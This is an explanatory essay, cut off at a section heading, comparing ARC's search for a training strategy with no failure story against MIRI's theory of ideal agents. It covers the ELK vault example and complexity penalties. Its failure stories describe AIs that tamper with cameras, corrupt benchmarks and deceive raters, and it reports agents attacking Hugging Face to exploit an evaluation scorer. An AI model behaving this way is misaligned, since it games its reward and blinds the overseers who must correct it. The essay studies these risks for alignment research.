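# A training strategy with no known counterexample or a theory of ideal agents: two aims for alignment theory

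## The two aims and how to compare them

AI alignment is the field that studies how to build AI systems that are trying to do what people want them to do, to use the definition Paul Christiano gave in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Much of the field's work consists of experiments on existing models. A smaller group of researchers works mostly with pen and paper, and they have disagreed about what this theoretical work should produce. Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before he turned to theory full time. He and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want a training strategy, meaning a procedure for training a model that is specific enough for someone to describe how it would fail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted a theory of what an ideal agent is, how it reasons and what it wants.

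### What training settles and what it leaves open

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, feed the network an input, score its output, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. This way of adjusting the weights is called gradient descent. Training on feedback means that the scores come from people who rate the answers or from a program that checks them.

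The score depends only on what the network does. Suppose a firm trains an assistant to keep its books, and an accountant grades the results. One network might learn to record the money correctly, while another might learn to produce books that the accountant will pass. As long as the accountant catches every error, the two networks behave the same way and get the same grades. Their behavior first differs when there is an error the accountant would miss, which may well happen after the firm has stopped grading.

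The natural remedy, penalising bad behaviour whenever it turns up, could backfire. Christiano explains in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the model may go on seeking reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made that outcome look more likely, and says current systems can already detect when someone is evaluating them. As an example of current behaviour, he describes a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. He argues that nothing conceptually new has to happen between that and a model that would try to take over a government, though he does not claim that this is bound to happen. When pressed, he guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

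More testing would help, but there is a limit to what testing alone can establish. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this limit mathematically. Suppose you need a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. You can't understand the code, so you can only run the program and watch its output. How many 1s do you need to see before you can be confident that it will never print a 0?

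Among programs of length $L$ that eventually print a 0, the longest time any of them takes to do so is a form of the Busy Beaver function, $BB(L)$. To be completely sure that a randomly chosen program of length $L$ will never print a 0, you have to watch it print 1s for that long. But $BB(L)$ grows faster than any computable function. Taking the average over all programs doesn't help much, even if nearly all the others are easy cases. There are about $2^L$ programs, so the average is about $BB(L)/2^L$. If some computable function stayed above that, you could multiply it by $2^L$ to get a computable function that stays above $BB(L)$, which is impossible.

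This result is about arbitrary programs and complete certainty. A trained network is not an arbitrary program, and developers can look at its weights, even if they can't yet say what most of them do. So passing a test is still evidence. But anyone who relies on it needs a further reason to expect the network to keep behaving as it did in the test, and the two aims are two ideas of where that reason might come from.

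### The first aim: a strategy that nobody can break on paper

Christiano's main worry is an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He calls such a system egregiously misaligned. A bookkeeping assistant would be egregiously misaligned if it concealed a transfer and then altered the log so that nobody would reverse it, but not if it misread an invoice through incompetence.

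The first aim is a competitive training strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible story of serious failure. A failure story, or counterexample, is a concrete sequence of events, consistent with what is known, in which the strategy produces a model that is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. In one possible failure story for the bookkeeper, the accountant grades the books against the bank statements, but the network becomes better than the accountant at following money through subsidiaries. The network finds a route for the money that leaves no trace on any statement the accountant reads. The resulting books earn a higher grade because they look healthier than honest ones would.

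Under Christiano's worst-case assumption, a single plausible failure story is enough to reject a strategy, however improbable the story is. ARC describes its method in the same terms and acknowledges the tradeoff. Researchers can quickly rule out most algorithms on paper without building them, but they may completely miss strategies that work because realistic networks have some helpful structure. That could be a serious mistake if real networks never learn anything as awkward as the failure stories suppose.

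A training strategy is "competitive" if it costs little more and performs little worse than the unsafe method it replaces. The extra cost is called the alignment tax. Without this condition the aim would be trivial, since a firm can always avoid a deceptive AI by not training one. Christiano told Filan that if handing work to AI is far more efficient than any alternative, people will find it hard to opt out even when they dislike where things are going. If a safe method cost ten times as much, most firms would probably keep using the unsafe one.

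Success would mean that the firm had a written recipe for training its bookkeeper, specifying which data to use, who grades what, and with which tools. The recipe would cost perhaps five per cent more than the usual one. Fraud investigators and rival researchers would have spent years trying to describe how it could produce a bookkeeper that cheats, and every story they came up with would have required a step that can't happen.

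The firm would still not have a proof, because a strategy with no known counterexample may have one that nobody has found. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every $n$ above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to $n$ have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture held in every case anyone tried, but it is false, and the smallest $n$ at which it fails is 906,150,257. A failed search for failure stories is stronger evidence the more thorough the search was, but here the system that might exploit a gap in the strategy could be cleverer than the people who looked for one.

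*Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced ARC that April as a new non-profit for intent alignment research. Its researchers now mostly try to explain why a network behaves as it does by deducing the behaviour from the weights. One of them, writing on ARC's site, describes the hope of estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe, without waiting to see one, and then training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant.

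### The second aim: a theory of ideal agents

An ideal agent is a mathematical description of a reasoner or decision-maker that meets a stated standard of rationality, whether or not anyone could build it. The best-known example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which takes actions in an unknown environment and receives an observation and a reward after each one. It considers every program that could be generating what it has seen so far and gives a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

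Demski and Garrabrant note that, under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer could run AIXI itself. AIXI also stands outside its environment, whereas a real machine is part of the world it reasons about, and MIRI has devoted much of its theoretical work to dealing with that difference. The second aim is to understand realistic agents as thoroughly as researchers already understand AIXI.

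For the firm with the bookkeeper, success here would give its developers an exact account of the difference between an agent that wants the books to be right and one that wants them to be approved, much as probability theory lets a gambler calculate a fair stake instead of arguing about it. The developers could then say precisely what they were trying to build, but they would still need a method for building it.

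Nate Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI's aim was to clear up confusions, which it calls deconfusion, so that later developers could see the problem clearly. He wrote that the aim was not to find solutions that directly tell anyone how to build a well-aligned system. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between their work and most other alignment research to the difference between science and engineering.

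How far such a theory falls short of a plan depends on how strong the theory is. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, use logic to distinguish the possibilities. Let $P(x)$ mean that we can understand and predict how an advanced AI system $x$ will act. A theory good enough to build an agent from the ground up must show $\exists x\,P(x)$, meaning that there is at least one such system. A theory good enough to analyse any system someone produces, including an opaque neural network, must show $\forall x\,P(x)$, which is a much stronger claim.

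Developers today train their systems by gradient descent instead of building them from theory, so they would need something much closer to the stronger version. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for the work on that ground, although the alignment researcher John Wentworth did. As Rice and Manheim read him, Christiano doubts even the weaker version, because he expects the details of good reasoning to be too messy for a precise theory to capture.

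MIRI is much older than ARC. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had decided that getting such a system to share human values was a serious problem, and the institute changed course. It focused its research on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018 and published its first research agenda in 2014.

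By 2020 MIRI's leaders had become pessimistic about this or any other research succeeding in time. MIRI began to scale back its alignment work, as *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* recounts, and from 2023 it turned to governance and public communication. In mid-2024 it parted ways with its agent-foundations researchers, who worked on the theory of ideal agents. One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why an organisation that wants a pause would not fund the research the pause is meant to make time for.

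MIRI now calls for a complete stop to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a MIRI channel for AI news and analysis, and reported six new governance papers and a sample treaty for a global halt. So the organisation most closely associated with the second aim has largely stopped pursuing it. This is some evidence that the work was going slowly, but weaker evidence against the aim itself, because MIRI thinks alignment research everywhere has been too slow.

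### Three tests

Neither aim has been reached, so a comparison has to be based on the intermediate results of work toward each. Three tests are useful for this.

Progress is *checkable* if an outsider can tell whether a step succeeded. The outsider may need to be good at mathematics or machine learning, but should not need to share the researchers' taste. A correct proof meets this standard, and so does a failure story accepted by whoever proposed the strategy. Soares conceded in 2018 that people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Christiano, in *Returning to ARC*, calls ARC's current programme a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that, if it fails, there is a significant chance he will know within 6–12 months. Both have a stake in the work they describe. An outsider can also verify every line of a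 theorem without knowing whether it brought a safe AI any closer, so it matters what the researchers said the step was for.

A payoff is *partial* if something useful remains when the goal is missed. With odds of success like Christiano's 10%, a sensible backer should expect most of the benefit to be of this kind. Rice and Manheim describe a modest defence of agent theory, which they call incidental utility. It holds that the research improves understanding of some topics that matter for safety, whether or not it is the best thing to work on. Their example is Wei Dai, who argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could go wrong. But partial results can also do harm. Dai worried that such research might speed up AI capabilities more than safety, and gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

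Guidance is *practical* if it would change what someone training a model today does, as when a team reads a failure story and changes how it collects feedback. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, criticised MIRI's agenda on roughly these grounds. He said that AIXI was a strong example of closely related work, but that it did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. This is a strict test for theory, which often takes decades to find a use. But Christiano expects that even a very successful effort to buy time for alignment would probably gain months or years, so a theory that needs decades may arrive too late to help.

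## Christiano's search for a training strategy with no failure story

In a 2021 essay on his research methodology, Christiano described how he looks for such a strategy. He acts as both the builder, who proposes a strategy, and the breaker, who looks for a counterexample. He illustrates the method with three strategies, each an attempt to fix the problem with the one before.

### Three strategies and how they fail

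The simplest strategy relies on human ratings. An AI watches the world through cameras and acts on it through motors. Developers train one network to predict what the cameras will record if the AI takes a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate how good each future looks, and the developers train another network to predict the ratings. The AI then searches through possible plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating.

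Write $v(a)$ for the video that the first network predicts for plan $a$, and $r(v)$ for the rating of a video $v$. The AI then chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; r(v(a)).$$

People care about what happens in the world, but the world affects this formula only through what the cameras record. If the best honest plan leads to a video that people would rate 8 out of 10, and another plan leads to a faked video that they would rate 9, a thorough enough search will pick the plan that leads to the faked video.

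Christiano's failure story explains how such a plan could exist. The predictive network comes to model the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain influence in ways that the network can predict but that nobody watching the video would see. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show the raters a fictional future, which could look much better than any the AI could really bring about. So the search settles on a plan that gathers resources and uses them to fake the video, even if nobody gave the AI a goal of deceiving anyone.

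Christiano doesn't know if or when this would happen. He thinks it is pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and under the worst-case assumption that is enough for a failure story. To check that the story holds together, he makes it more concrete. In one version, an AI designing a computing cluster corrupts the benchmarks its developers use to estimate the cluster's performance.

A natural remedy is to help the raters. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to several copies of an AI assistant. Together they can answer questions that the person couldn't answer alone. Developers then train a new assistant to match the team, give the person copies of that assistant, and repeat. Such assistants could point out consequences of a plan that a rater would miss. AI debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, is a related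 method, and Christiano wants one failure story that covers all methods of this kind.

In this story, an AI learns how the world works by watching a great deal of video. Gradient descent searches through a huge range of possible models of physics and finds a good one. The model predicts camera footage, but also things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. Those predictions are worth money, and nothing else can supply them. But the search was far larger than any calculation the finished AI can do, and it produced too many intermediate results for the network to store in its weights. So nobody can divide the search among assistants, as they could with a chain of reasoning of manageable length.

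If the developers refuse to use the model, they fall behind competitors who do. But if they use it, they are again relying on the cameras, and the AI may find a plan in which computers outside anyone's view end up faking the footage. The model can predict what those computers will do, but the assistants have no way to get that prediction out of it.

Christiano had already worked on this gap in 2020, under the name "inaccessible information". He defines accessible information as the smallest set of facts that includes whatever people can check directly and whatever a model will tell them correctly once it has learned to give them other facts in the set. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because people can wait and hear it. Her thoughts are inaccessible, although a model that predicts her speech well probably represents them somewhere.

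Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. He worries that people who can only ask their AIs about accessible facts would lose to rival AIs in the same way. People need access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going for them, whereas an AI's access to almost any ambitious long-term goal is enough to create a danger.

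Imitative generalization is an attempt to close the gap. Ordinary training searches among models that people can't read, so this strategy searches among models that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. Think of such a model as a set of notes $z$ about how the world works. A person reads the notes and uses them to predict the data $D$, which here is the video. The developers look for the notes with the highest value of

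$$\log p(z) + \log p(D \mid z),$$

where $p(z)$ is how plausible the person finds the notes and $p(D \mid z)$ is the probability that the person, using the notes, gives to what the cameras really recorded. If this worked, the person would know what the AI would otherwise have known alone, and could tell whether something had tampered with the cameras.

The failure story for this one is stranger. Suppose the best notes describe the world atom by atom, and include a simple rule for reading the video off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. Now add a statement $h$ about something people care about, such as "these atoms are a person, and someone is lying to her". The score becomes

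$$\log p(z) + \log p(h \mid z) + \log p(D \mid z, h).$$

The atoms already determine what the video shows, so $p(D \mid z, h) = p(D \mid z)$ and the last term doesn't change. The middle term is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be above zero. Adding $h$ never raises the score, and lowers it unless the reader was already certain of $h$, so the search will prefer notes that predict every pixel and leave out the person.

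After a little inspection, Christiano found that this can't happen as he had told it, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world, and no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes itself. He then repaired the story so that the AI must treat some of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than ours, or simpler than ours and alien. Human concepts would still reduce plausibility without improving the predictions. He thinks the repaired story could probably happen, but allows that more detail might expose another contradiction.

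The repair seems reasonable to me, but it replaced "atoms", which was definite enough for someone to prove the story impossible, with "alien concepts", which is too vague for such a proof.

### Choosing the next step

One commenter compared the method to a technique for writing software automatically. The aim is to show that $\exists s\,\forall w\;\mathrm{Safe}(s,w)$, meaning that some strategy $s$ is safe in every plausible world $w$. Nobody can consider all the worlds, so you keep a short list of troublesome ones. You find a strategy that is safe in every world on the list, look for a new world in which it fails, add that world, and repeat. Each step is much easier than the original problem. In software, a machine can sometimes prove that no troublesome case remains, whereas Christiano has to rely on people being unable to think of another one.

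If Christiano can't find a failure story for a strategy, he adds detail to the strategy, because failures are easier to find in something concrete. The detail also guards against a fault that Yudkowsky had found in amplification, since a vague strategy can be reinterpreted to avoid each failure story in turn. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained that he saw no "concrete setup and consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" in which the whole scheme worked. He thought Christiano's replies would answer one question in ways that made other difficulties worse.

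If every strategy already has a failure story, Christiano tries to design a new strategy that avoids those failures. When he can't, he adds detail to the stories, hoping that one will turn out to be implausible, as the story about atoms did.

Adding detail to a failure story sometimes reveals an assumption about the world that would rule the story out. Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption: whatever plan an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, people could use AI to follow an equally effective plan on their own behalf. He may adopt such an assumption and discard the stories that violate it. Because a researcher could rescue any strategy by assuming away whatever breaks it, Christiano states the assumption openly and explains why it excuses the failure. Another commenter thought the field was too reluctant to make such assumptions, and asked whether he could assume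 that a trained model's wrong predictions carry little risk. That would be a very large concession for a worst-case method, since many failure stories begin with something unlikely.

### Two ways to succeed, and the odds

The best outcome is a precise strategy for which nobody can tell a failure story. Christiano would then implement it and see how it works in practice. He also counts a negative result as a success. If he keeps finding failure stories, he tries to combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, or at least of which simple situations make egregious misalignment seem inevitable. Such an account could show what further facts about the world any working strategy must depend on.

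In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works, a figure he says comes largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Ten years earlier he would have given a much lower figure, and he felt he had made a lot of progress since. He also thinks that problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. Even for P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, researchers have found results about why it is so hard.

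But those problems have exact statements, and Christiano admits his is "incredibly imprecise". He lists feasibility among his biggest concerns with the method. His 10% estimate for ARC in 2026 is about a particular programme and includes a deadline, so it is not an update of the earlier figure.

Christiano expects the work to go quickly because it is often easier to think of one way a strategy could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He can also use simple or extreme toy cases, since a strategy meant to work in the worst case has to handle those too. A strategy that survives a wide range of cases also has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. A commenter objected that ruling out every plausible failure story would seem to require understanding the strategy's behaviour. Christiano replied that researchers can move fast until they reach a strategy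 that is hard to break, and that they were still a long way from one.

Another objection to the toy cases is that real networks don't learn to simulate physics atom by atom or to deduce theorems from a list of axioms. Christiano agrees, but he expects powerful models to do some things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, and he doubts that a technique that fails on simple thinking will work on complicated thinking. A larger and messier network is more likely to contain *some* part with a given helpful property, such as a neuron that people can interpret, but safety may depend on *every* part having that property, which seems less likely.

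Christiano expected that even after theorists found a very good strategy, the applied work would eventually exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude. Someone would have to write and debug the code, collect the data and measure the cost. Theory might show that the safe method's extra cost is bounded, but it matters a great deal whether the method costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times. He also gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theory and experiment to proceed in parallel.

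### Who decides what is plausible?

The method depends on which failure stories count as "plausible", because too loose a standard would rule out every strategy and too strict a standard would rule out almost none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, asked where Christiano drew the line and offered five grades of caution.

| Grade | When the developer is satisfied |
|---|---|
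| Naive | There is a story about how the strategy works |
| Typical-case | After a hard search for failures, failure doesn't look like the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | There is also an argument that the strategy won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

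Kokotajlo expected many AI labs to settle for the naive grade and the better ones to reach typical-case. He considered Christiano's method worst-case and guessed that MIRI wanted the security mindset. He also pointed out that worst-case work becomes ordinary paranoia if the standard of plausibility is loose, and typical-case work if it is strict.

Christiano saw a spectrum between worst-case work and ordinary paranoia, and didn't think anyone needed to draw a firm line. He was content if the most plausible remaining failure became less plausible over time. He regarded the security mindset as a later stopping point for the same method. If researchers searched for a while without finding a failure story, they could try to write an argument that none was possible, although he expected them to rely more on experiments by then.

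Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for his Alignment Newsletter, went further. He argued that one failure story seems to apply to every training strategy, because you can never fully control what patterns of thought a network learns. In this story, the designers fail to consider some circumstance $C$, and the network learns a rule of thumb $H$ that works in every circumstance they did consider. When $C$ happens, $H$ fails and the AI does something unsafe. Shah couldn't see why this story should be disqualified when Christiano's were allowed.

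Christiano answered that he starts from much the same place, but then wants to know what about $H$ and $C$ makes the AI kill you. He considers a story plausible if all its details can be filled in plausibly. He would first ask what kind of model could behave well throughout training and still turn dangerous later. Then he would try to refute the story by finding a different model that does even better in training, or that gradient descent would learn more readily. If such a model exists, the story needs a reason why training didn't produce it.

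Nobody can fill in a billion weights this way, so Christiano asks for more detail a limited number of times and then accepts the story. He treats a story as plausible until something proves it implausible, which he calls a pretty low bar. Shah didn't think they disagreed about any of this, but he said he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's judgments. That is a more serious problem for the method than Shah made it sound. A counterexample in mathematics convinces people whatever their intuitions are, but Shah, a careful reader who liked the method, still couldn't tell which counterexamples counted here.

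### The lesson of cryptography

Christiano's best precedent for such a loose standard is the early history of modern cryptography. Researchers began by telling stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret. They only gradually arrived at definitions they could prove theorems about, such as semantic security, which requires, roughly, that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper with limited computing power no useful information about its content. Christiano thinks alignment could be at the earlier stage, with a precise problem that researchers have not yet managed to define.

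Wei Dai said the comparison with cryptography had made him much more pessimistic, and he asked why it hadn't had the same effect on Christiano. Cryptographers have exact definitions and proofs, which alignment researchers lack, yet attackers still break systems that come with proofs of security.

Christiano answered that theorists can usually foresee such attacks. He expected that, for almost any practical system with a security proof, someone with his theoretical background could fairly quickly describe attacks the proof doesn't cover. In his view, the attacks succeed because people in the industry don't care enough to prevent them. He suggested testing this on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, by comparing a published theoretical model of it with a modern implementation. After a quick skim, he guessed that the model's weaknesses were more or less obvious and that its authors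 knew about them. He also doubted that security was a close parallel, since alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

If he is right about this, the history of cryptography favours his method, because the method consists of listing attacks before anyone builds the system. But this was only an expectation, and he had not gone through the cases. He said he might become more pessimistic if someone showed him examples of analyses that had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. Dai still has a fair point that even if Christiano's search succeeded, "we can't think of an attack" would be a weaker guarantee than the proofs that have already failed in cryptography.

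### A strange failure or the default?

An early version of the essay described egregious misalignment as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", a phrase that has since been removed. Yudkowsky called this a bizarre way to describe what he saw as the default result of optimising for almost anything, and one that nobody yet knew how to avoid. He argued that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off, so a powerful system will tend to seek both. He worried that a newcomer at an AI company would conclude that ordinary training on human ratings was safe and that a model would turn against people only if someone added unusual code to cause it.

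Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet it is safe to bet that a real bridge will stay up, because engineers don't choose designs at random. The reply was that this depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stands.

Christiano mostly accepted the point about defaults. He said that wildly insecure software is also the default in some sense, but that if he wrote a program that then searched for ingenious ways to kill him, he would still feel he had made an avoidable mistake. He saw no important disagreement with Yudkowsky about AIs tending to seek power. He meant that people should be able to prevent the failure without giving up AI, whatever experiments reveal about neural networks.

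Christiano acknowledged that changing his mind about this intuition would change his conclusion. If someone asked him for a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, he would wonder why that should be possible at all. So a reader who shares Yudkowsky's sense of the problem has good reason to put the odds of success well below 25%, though the method might still be worth trying for the hard cases it uncovers.

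### Do the stories predict anything?

A failure story only has to be possible, so the absence of a matching event doesn't refute it. But rejecting strategies because of such stories would be hard to justify if real systems never did anything similar. At least one real case can now be compared with the cameras. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July seemed to have done so mainly to understand their evaluation's scorer.

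As in Christiano's story, the agents turned their attention from the task to whatever was judging it. But his story is about an AI that deceives people, while these agents focused on an automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident also took place during an evaluation, so it did not test the training strategy in the story. And AI systems had been exploiting flaws in their scoring for years, so people could have expected something like this without Christiano's story.

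Knowing such stories didn't make the agents' motives easy to guess, either. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had commented on a draft of Christiano's essay in 2021. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that she had wrongly assumed the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks. A failure story can show that a strategy leaves room for a model to misbehave, but the model may do so for a different reason, or in a different way, from the one in the story.

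The method makes one prediction that experiments could refute: a strategy with no known failure story will not fail badly when someone builds it. No strategy in the essay reached the stage where this could be tested.

### How the method does on the three tests

Progress can be checked when the builder accepts the counterexample, and Christiano accepted all three counterexamples to his own strategies. This would be stronger evidence if rivals had proposed the strategies and accepted that they failed. The story about atoms is more encouraging because anyone can follow why it failed, whoever told it. Shah's difficulty shows how much of the rest depends on one person's judgment. An independent group could compensate by testing whether its members reach the same verdicts separately, but the essay reports no such test.

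Christiano did not find a strategy, but his search had a fairly good partial result. In all three failures, the AI knows a fact that matters to people, and the training gives them no reliable way to learn it. That problem is much narrower than alignment as a whole, and ARC made it the subject of its report on latent knowledge later the same year. The search did not produce a general account of why alignment is hard, which by itself would have counted as a success.

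The essay's clearest guidance for people who train models is a warning that raters who judge only how outcomes look, even with help from capable assistants, may reward a model for controlling what they see. The essay offers no alternative procedure. In his replies to Dai, though, Christiano described how he would test a promising strategy before relying on it. He would try inputs chosen to make the model misbehave, and he would make the training as bad as possible in every way that, according to his safety argument, should not matter. If the model then misbehaved, the argument would be wrong, and the team would find out before a failure could be catastrophic.

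## Eliciting latent knowledge: counterexamples sought in public

All three strategies in Christiano's essay failed because an AI knew something that its training gave people no reliable way to learn. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) focused on that problem, which they called ELK, and played several more rounds of builder and breaker. Early in 2022, ARC offered money to anyone who proposed a strategy that its existing counterexamples did not defeat.

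### The vault and the two reporters

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and many locks, motors and other devices. Nobody can work out how to operate them all against a clever thief, so an AI does it. As in Christiano's first strategy, a network called the predictor forecasts the camera footage, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera.

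Extra cameras and more attentive guards would catch some of the tricks, but Christiano and colleagues doubt this would keep working as the plans became more sophisticated. They also dislike the idea of people installing more and more sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

If the predictor predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, its calculations must reflect the trick, or it would have got the footage wrong. In that sense, it contains latent knowledge of the theft. The developers add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answered no whenever the diamond was gone, people could reject the bad plans without understanding how the trick worked.

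The obvious way to train a reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can tell what happened, and reward the reporter for matching their answers. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI does things people can't follow. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes this as plausible at first sight, but two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

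The report assumes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and probabilities for each. The person's net has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It checks what is at each point in space, finds the diamond in the thief's bag, and answers that it has left the room.
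- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

When people can tell what happened, both reporters give the right answer. When a thief fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe. If training produces the simulator, the reporter is useless exactly when people need it, and the AI's search will again favour plans that fool them.

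A predictor could do at least some of its reasoning with a Bayes net, though real networks probably don't reason with a single tidy one. Under the worst-case assumption, that possibility is enough for a counterexample. ARC had also tried other simple kinds of predictor and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

The report sets a stricter standard for what counts as a failure than Christiano's essay does. The breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer and knew it was wrong. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies, but someone replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft. The report does not formally define knowledge and leaves the final decision to human judgment, but this causes little trouble because its counterexamples are clear.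 The stricter standard does less to resolve Rohin Shah's difficulty with the earlier essay, which was about whether the imagined world was plausible.

### Better answers to train on

The builder first improves the strategy by asking harder questions. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then tells the developers what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will give wrong answers in training, and the translator will do better.

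The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter catches anything a human operator did, as long as the predictor detected it, so it matches the translator on every training question. It fails later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows.

Perhaps people could learn such facts with help from AI assistants trained by debate or iterated amplification. The report generously assumes that these methods work and that the assistants are honest. The breaker's answer is similar to the one in Christiano's essay. Gradient descent might find a very good model of the world with far less compute than any process of inquiry that people can follow. In the report's example, a network that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than one that only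 predicts how it folds. A competitive strategy couldn't use that much extra compute, so the AI may still understand things that people don't. The reporter can then simulate people who have learned everything they could within the compute budget.

The builder next tries imitative generalization, which fails much as it did in Christiano's essay, because the notes that best predict the footage may not mention diamonds.

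Each of these proposals produces better answers, but people still supply them, and a good enough model of those people will reproduce their answers. ARC therefore suspected that better data alone could not solve the problem. A strategy would probably also have to penalise something about how the reporter works internally.

### A price on complexity

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, whereas the translator only needs a kind of dictionary. So the builder proposes a penalty on complexity. Let $L$ be the reporter's loss on the training questions, which is zero if it gets them all right, and let $K$ be the number of bits it takes to describe the reporter. Training then looks for the reporter with the lowest

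$$L + \lambda K,$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a bit. ARC's sample code sets $\lambda$ to 0.1, though it measures complexity by the size of the weights instead of counting bits.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 5,000 bits to describe how a person reasons, and that the person has 100 concepts that matter for the questions. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so $L = 0$ for both and only the penalty matters.

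| Bits to translate one concept | Translator's penalty | Simulator's penalty | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 500 | Translator |
| 50 | 500 | 500 | Neither |
| 80 | 800 | 500 | Simulator |

Raising $\lambda$ doesn't change the winner, because it multiplies both penalties. The simulator wins whenever modelling the person takes fewer bits than translating the predictor's concepts.

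The builder can try to reduce the number of bits the translator needs by training a separate reporter for each question. If "Is the diamond in the room?" involves only three concepts, then at 80 bits each the translator needs 240 bits, while the simulator still needs a model of the whole person. But the number of bits needed to model the person stays the same however large the predictor becomes, and the number needed for translation has no obvious limit. At 2,000 bits per concept, even the single-question translator needs 6,000 bits, which is more than the simulator needs.

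Translation could take this much computation if the predictor's concepts were very different from ours. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to start from fields and work up through atoms, molecules and solid objects. Christiano and colleagues say this example isn't especially realistic and that the problem couldn't keep getting worse forever, because the physical world has limited complexity.

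"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" makes the point more exactly with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that drifts diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator uses people's rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator can be simpler than the translator.

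Mistakes in the training answers can also change the result. With the invented numbers, the translator leads by 300 at 20 bits per concept. If people mislabel enough cases to add more than 300 to its loss, training chooses the simulator instead, because the simulator makes the same mistakes they do. ARC set this problem aside for the time being because it had several ideas for reducing errors, including AI critics that point out how a person might be wrong, and because training could still choose the simulator even if the answers were perfect.

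### Speed, and where the reporter looks

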